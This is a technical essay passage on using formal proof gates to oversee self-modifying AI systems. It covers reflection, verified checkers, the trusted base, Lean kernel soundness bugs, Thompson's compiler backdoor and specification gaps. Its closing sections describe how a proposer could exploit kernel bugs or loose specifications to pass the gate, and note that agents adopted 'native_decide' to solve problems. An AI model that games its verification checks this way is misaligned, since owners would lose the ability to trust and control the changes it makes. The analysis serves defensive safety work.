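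The project is an early experiment. Much of the code around the proved instructions has been tested but not proved, and the developers are reconsidering their approach because a verified compiler now looks promising. A forum post, *Proposal: Optimized Verified EVM Interpreters for ZK*, objects that writing assembly this way gives up compilers' optimisations and makes the code harder to maintain. Both are reasons to prefer a different template, such as a verified compiler, rather than return to separate proofs.

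### Proof by reflection

In proof by reflection, the check is a program that decides whether a statement is true, and a theorem guarantees that its positive answers are correct. The toy language allows a very short example.

```lean
def ok : Prog → Bool
  | .const n     => n == 0
  | .budget      => true
  | .request     => false
  | .half p      => ok p
  | .smaller p q => ok p || ok q
```

The theorem, `ok_safe`, is that `Safe p` holds for every program `p` with `ok p = true`. The proof is by induction on `p`. Paying nothing is safe, and so is paying the whole budget. Half of a safe payment is safe, and the smaller of two payments is safe if either one is.

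The complete proof that `v1` is safe is then `ok_safe v1 rfl`, where `rfl` makes Lean's kernel run `ok` on `v1` and confirm that it returns `true`. The proof would be just as short for a controller with a million parts, and `ok` would visit each part at most once. However, `ok` rejects some safe programs, such as `.half (.const 1)`, which always outputs 0 because Lean rounds ½ down.

This method only shortens proofs of statements that the logic could already prove. So despite the similar name, it does not need the kind of reflection principle that Fallenstein and Kumar obtained by assuming a large cardinal. Milawa's verified tactics work in the same way.

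### Was reflection worth the trouble?

By 1981, Robert Boyer and J Moore had extended their theorem prover so that a user could write a function that simplifies formulas, prove that it never changes their meaning, and have the prover run it as compiled code. They verified a function that cancels equal terms on both sides of an equation, and the proof took one of them only a day.

In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, Harrison (1995) found only one major prover that had used reflection, and even its users rarely did. He found no convincing evidence for advocates' claim that proofs built from primitive steps would be hopelessly slow. Most of the time spent on proofs was users' thinking time. A prover could also search for a proof by any fast method and carry out only the successful steps in the logic.

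Harrison chose a hard test case, binary decision diagrams, which represent logical formulas compactly. Building them from primitive steps was about 40 times slower than running an ordinary program. Harrison considered a slowdown of this size significant but unlikely to make a feasible proof infeasible, and concluded that reflection was not yet ready to extend what provers could do.

Despite this objection, Harrison recommended templates he called "proforma" theorems, which a user proves once and then applies to particular cases. One example covers all polynomials in one variable by representing each as a list of coefficients. `capped_limited` is a theorem of this kind.

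The best-known evidence on the other side is Georges Gonthier's 2005 Coq proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof depends on checking 633 map fragments, some of which have far too many colourings for a person to examine. Gonthier wrote the checking program in Coq's own language and proved it correct, and Coq then ran it as part of the proof. This showed that a major theorem could be proved by reflection, but not how long the same proof would have taken in primitive steps.

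Gross and colleagues did make such a comparison on a simpler task, removing additions of zero from programs with many nested variable definitions. Their verified engine took about 10 seconds for 5,000 definitions, while Coq's ordinary rewriting tactics, which construct a detailed proof, were on track to time out at a few hundred. They also report that the time for every existing method that constructs such a proof grows at least with the square of the number of definitions, which is worse than any constant slowdown. They traced the delays in detail and argue that any proof assistant designed like Coq would probably have them, whereas Harrison had blamed much of the slowness of his day on poor programming.

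The new engine also generated code for P-384, a widely used cryptographic standard on which the old version of Fiat Cryptography had timed out. This is weaker evidence for reflection than it seems, because the old version already relied on reflection for part of its work. The comparison is mainly between a better and a worse use of the same technique.

Harrison's criticism was fair in 1995, but it no longer holds for large generated programs. The argument about thinking time is also weaker now. When an AI agent finds a proof in minutes and the system changes every few hours, a checker that takes 40 times as long can delay the whole process.

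### Checking an optimiser's output

Translation validation checks each program an optimiser produces, leaving the optimiser itself unverified. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to combine random search with proof. The optimiser starts with correct machine code for a cryptographic function, then repeatedly reorders operations or substitutes equivalent instructions, times the result on the actual processor, and keeps the change unless it slows the code.

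The optimiser's changes don't need their own proofs, because a separate checker compares the finished code with the program that Fiat Cryptography generated. Kuepper and colleagues proved once, in Coq, that the checker accepts only code that behaves like the original. The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and stores each expression in a standard form. For example, it sorts the terms of a sum, so x + y and y + x become the same entry. The programs have no branches or loops, so the checker needs only one pass through each and no hints from the optimiser.

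On average across ten types of processor, the code ran 1.74 times as fast as the output of GCC, a standard compiler. This arrangement suits self-modification well because designers can use any search method they like and replace it without changing any proofs.

The CryptOpt checker constructs the correctness argument for each candidate itself, whereas a proof gate needs a proof supplied with each one. The checker can do this only because it handles a narrow class of changes.

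### Where templates stop

Kuepper and colleagues designed their checker together with the optimiser so that it would recognise the optimiser's transformations. They also tried the optimiser on code from the Bitcoin library libsecp256k1, where its output was on average 4 percent faster than hand-optimised assembly. They could not verify this output, because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program to compare it with.

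Erbsen and colleagues similarly handled one algebraic change outside their general pipeline. They replaced 19 × (a × b) with (19 × a) × b, which is faster to compute because 19 × a still fits in 64 bits. They made this change for one prime and gave it its own proof.

In the budget controller, `ok` handles any arrangement of the five existing constructs, however large. To let the system pay a third of the remaining money, someone would have to add a construct to `Prog`, define its effect in `spend`, and extend both `ok` and the proof of `ok_safe`. A template is therefore most useful for routine changes, such as new settings, faster code for the same function or support for another processor, but a self-improving system's most important changes may be ones its designers did not foresee.

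### Could the system prove its own templates?

Nothing in principle prevents it, since a template is an ordinary theorem that the kernel can check like any other. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because a statement such as `ok_safe` concerns a controller's cost, not what the gate's logic can prove. If C were written to accept an unsafe change, the template would be false, and a sound kernel would reject its proof.

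The system can use the new check without adding it to the gate. In `ok_safe v1 rfl`, the kernel runs `ok` while checking the proof, so the gate can stay fixed however many new templates the system proves. Running a compiled version of the check outside the kernel is faster, by a factor of about 10 for the engine of Gross and colleagues. But the gate's soundness then depends on the translation and the compiler being correct, and adding the compiled check changes the gate.

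The system also has to choose a template worth proving. It could look through its past changes for proofs that differ only in a number or a component, replace that part with a variable, and search for the weakest condition under which the proof still works. For example, it might derive the condition `m ≤ 50` from proofs for thresholds of 40, 45 and 50. But language models may generalise badly, as the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library were mostly too specialised to reuse.

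A template saves effort overall after T/s changes, where T is the effort of proving it and s is the effort it saves on each change. Small templates like `capped_limited` take almost no effort to prove. The zlib theorem, which covers every compression level, gives a rough idea of the effort a large one takes. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that Lean developer Kim Morrison and Claude Code built the verified library in about 660 sessions between February 19 and April 22, 2026.

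Suppose a template took the same 62 days of continuous work, and each change it covered would otherwise have needed 17.8 hours of proving, as in the earlier estimate for a fast prover without a cache. The template would save time overall once it had covered 84 changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 changes in a full run, and they were of many different kinds. A template that takes this much work makes sense only for a system that is expected to make the same kind of change for a long time.

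## What an accepted proof still leaves to trust

After the gate accepts a one-line proof that `v1` is safe, the budget is still secure only if the definition of safety is right, the kernel has no bug, and the computer runs `v1` as assumed in the proof. The trusted base is everything that must be correct but is not proved correct. For a self-modifying system, it has six layers.

| Layer | What the owners assume | How the budget controller could fail |
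|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement excludes everything they want to exclude | `Safe` allows `.const 0`, which never pays anyone |
| Logic and axioms | Whatever they prove is true | A contradictory axiom makes every version provably safe |
| Kernel | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets `.request` through the gate |
| Compiler and runtime | The running program does what its source describes | A faulty minimum function makes `v0` overspend |
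| Hardware | The chip behaves as the processor model describes | One flipped bit turns a balance of 100 into 228 |
| Installation | The gate installs exactly the file it checked | Someone swaps the file after the check |

### The logic and its axioms

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The Lean Language Reference names three standard axioms and calls them benign. In such a list, `sorryAx` marks an unfinished proof, and `Lean.trustCompiler` marks one that relies on compiled code, such as a proof using the `native_decide` tactic that Li and colleagues' agents adopted. A gate can reject any proof that depends on an axiom other than the standard three.

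Whether Lean's rules and axioms could prove something false is a mathematical question. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino compare Lean's logic with ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, the large infinities that Fallenstein and Kumar also used. Earlier work showed that either both systems are consistent or neither is. Bresolin and Mamino prove that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in this set theory. Most statements about what a program does can take this form, so trusting Lean's logic about programs means trusting this set theory.

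These are pen-and-paper results. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, a POPL talk from January 2026, notes in its abstract that nobody has formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports an error in the earlier pen-and-paper theory. One of that theory's theorems, that an expression has essentially only one type, is now a conjecture. The soundness of the logic does not depend on this conjecture, but proofs that a checker works correctly do.

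### Bugs in the kernel

According to Carneiro, no soundness bug was reported in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel, such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and Carneiro attributes the bugs to complicated interactions among the kernel's many features. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

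On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check on one unusual kind of type definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes Lean's developers as saying they had a fix ready an hour later. The release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug also worked through comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs.

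Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but a version from a week earlier had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Three more faults followed in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models to look for weaknesses. The table lists the July bug and the three in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Each of the four made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any theorem.

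| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | The kernel omitted a check on some type definitions | No, but an older nanoda had a separate bug that let the same proof pass |
| August 21 | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on earlier questions | No |
| August 21 | The kernel treated an ill-formed expression as harmless | Yes |
| August 21 | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | No |

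A gate that required approval from both the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped three of the four. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the August faults need deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten developers who check only their own code. A proof gate is exposed to them because its proofs come from an untrusted proposer.

### Independent and verified checkers

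Lean's Kernel Arena, a public website, compares 36 proof checkers, some of them variants of others, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. In late November 2026, its scored tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs, while several newer checkers accepted at least one. These results are only moderately reassuring, because a test suite can include only faults that someone has already thought of.

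Running extra checkers takes little time. Checking Mathlib took 33.7 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16.0 minutes with nanoda, and about one minute with nano-lean, the fastest entry.

Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, is a Lean program, so Carneiro can use Lean to prove things about it. It can check all of Mathlib. Carneiro measured it at 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. In the Arena, it took 40.3 minutes and accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it failed to accept seven of the valid ones.

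Carneiro has proved four central functions correct, apart from some unfinished parts. These functions include the one that works out an expression's type and the one that decides whether two expressions are equal by definition. The proofs still rely on the conjecture about types. They do not cover inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their members, as with `Prog` and `Reached` in the budget controller. They also do not cover the function that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. Nobody can use the kernel without that function, so Lean4Lean is not yet a verified replacement.

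The effort has already exposed a bug. Carneiro could not prove a fact about a shortcut in the code because a counter could overflow. The overflow also made it possible to prove a contradiction in the official kernel. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Lean4Lean is less useful as an independent check because its code closely follows the official kernel's. *Lean-for-Lean*, its page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, warns that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs, and it did share the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

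MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a similar project for Rocq. Its developers formalised Rocq's logic and verified a checker, both inside Rocq, and found a bug in Rocq in the process. Their soundness proof assumes that every calculation in the logic ends. This assumption is false for Lean, whose logic allows some calculations that never end, so Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls. Gödel's theorem implies that neither Rocq nor Lean can prove itself sound without extra assumptions.

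Comparator can run nanoda alongside the official kernel, in which case only one of the two has to be correct. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the user must still trust the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox that isolates the untrusted code, and the operating system and hardware. The user must also not have compiled the submitted solution before the check, because its code could have altered the challenge file. A self-modifying system therefore should not run any of a candidate's code where that code could change the statement the gate will check.

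### A correct program on a faulty runtime

The verified zlib library shows how much a proof can leave uncovered. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent fuzzed the library, running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The blogger first removed the library's theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzing programs ran the code more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code.

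They did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program. When asked for an extremely large amount of memory, the routine that reserves space for certain arrays could allocate a tiny block, and the program would then write past the end of it. This fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

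The test is good evidence for verification, because both faults were outside the proofs. The blogger compares it with 2011 tests of CompCert, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

Runtime faults are especially serious for a proof gate because Lean's kernel uses the same runtime as the programs it checks. The overflowing counter in August was one such fault. In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported another, in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screenshot of Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked, although the kernel's own logic was not at fault.

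### Thompson's backdoor

A compiler can also carry a flaw that appears in nobody's source code. Ken Thompson described how in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", and *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* retells it in four steps:

1. An attacker changes a compiler's source code so that it secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, such as one that checks passwords.
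2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes when compiling that.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler and installs it everywhere.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

From then on, the source code of both the compiler and the program under attack is clean. But each time someone compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both changes. The changes survive any number of generations, and only someone who examines the machine code can find them.

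In the earlier notation, K is the compiler's source code and M₁ = M₀(K) is the first machine-code compiler built from it. A proof about K applies to M₁ only if M₀ is correct. Thompson's attack corrupts M₀, so every later compiler can be corrupt even though the proof about K is valid.

CakeML avoids the problem because its theorem is about the machine code derived inside HOL4, and a backdoor in that code would make the theorem false. Ebner's proof about the finished bytes of a JavaScript engine gives similar protection, as do the machine-code proofs for Milawa and Candle. CompCert's theorem does not, because another compiler has to compile CompCert itself.

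These proofs reduce the danger but do not eliminate it. HOL4 is itself a compiled program, so a backdoor aimed at it could make it accept a false theorem about CakeML. If the proofs are stored, a sceptic can run them through several checkers built with different compilers, and an attacker would have to corrupt every tool involved. The Arena includes con-agua, a checker written in x86-64 assembly language, which needs no compiler.

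### Hardware and installation

A proof about machine code assumes that the chip follows the formal processor model. Tests can compare the two only on the cases they include. A chip can also execute every instruction correctly and still leak secrets through timing, as Spectre and Meltdown showed. Random hardware errors are easier to guard against during the proof check, because the gate can repeat it on a second machine, but the installed version remains exposed to them for as long as it runs.

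Installation can go wrong even without an attacker. Lean uses GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean produce false results in rare cases. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean's portable Linux releases included such a version, inherited from an old build environment. A proof about Lean's source code would not have revealed this. A gate should therefore record a hash of the complete candidate, including its libraries, before the check, and compare it with a hash of what is installed. This comparison still relies on the program that copies and starts the files.

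### Specifications that are met but wrong

A proof checker cannot detect when a true theorem fails to state the intended property. In Ma and colleagues' study of software fixes, most of the faulty specifications left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

Behaviour that a specification leaves open can do harm even when every answer is correct. The response time of Chlipala's email server could reveal what is in the boss's inbox, and so could the order of an employee's messages. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* points out that a specification that allows any order lets the server use the fastest one, but also lets it use an order that depends on the boss's mail.

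Chlipala's menu remedy would require the server to use one fixed order, such as "newest first" or "alphabetical by sender". Chlipala and colleagues have used this approach to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks, and a similar one to prove that hardware prevents secrets from leaking between servers.

The budget controller has the same weakness. `Safe` limits only the size of a payment, so a controller with access to confidential files could pay 40 or 41 units depending on what they contain, and an outsider who saw the payments could decode that information.

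Letting the proposer supply part of the statement is riskier still. Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition blank. Reservoir gives an example in which the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The solver can instead enter the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir therefore requires an additional check of such solutions, possibly by a person. In a Lean community discussion, one participant called automatically generating challenge files from an AI's work an easy trap, because comparator assumes that the challenge file is always trustworthy.

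### Searching against the gate

These gaps matter more for a self-modifying system than for ordinary software because the system tries many candidates and keeps only those that pass. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a gap in the specification. If such candidates were exactly as likely to pass as the others, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of 100 accepted changes exploited the gap.

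But exploiting a gap can make a candidate easier to prove. Suppose the prover succeeds on every candidate that exploits the gap and on a tenth of the others. About 1 percent of accepted changes would then exploit it, and the chance that at least one in 100 does would rise to about 63 percent. If these changes also score well on whatever the system is optimizing, a learning proposer will produce more of them, even if no one intends it to. Li and colleagues' agents adopted `native_decide` simply because it helped them solve problems.

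An error in the statement also lasts longer than an error in the code. A later version may happen to rewrite a faulty routine, but the gate applies the same statement to every change.

The kernel is exposed to the same kind of search, and AI models are already good at finding its faults. They helped find all four bugs in the earlier table and the one that Trail of Bits reported. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another kernel bug, which did not affect comparator. People found these bugs to report them, but a proposer that found one first could use it to pass the gate.

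People can examine a small, fixed checker and statement much more closely than a system that keeps changing. `Safe` is one line long, and reviewers need to study it only once. When someone finds an exploit in the checker, developers can add it to the tests for all later checkers. If the system has stored its proofs, its owners can recheck all of them after fixing a bug in the checker and find out whether any version exploited it, though they can't undo what that version did in the meantime.

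This reply is convincing for the checker, especially if a gate requires several independent checkers to agree. But the Collatz case shows that a single proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers, so the owners also need to keep the checkers up to date, which means changing a supposedly fixed gate from outside. The reply is much weaker for the specification, because every correct checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Studying a one-line statement closely helps only if a reviewer thinks of the harmful behaviour it fails to exclude, and a more capable proposer may find behaviours that its reviewers never imagined.
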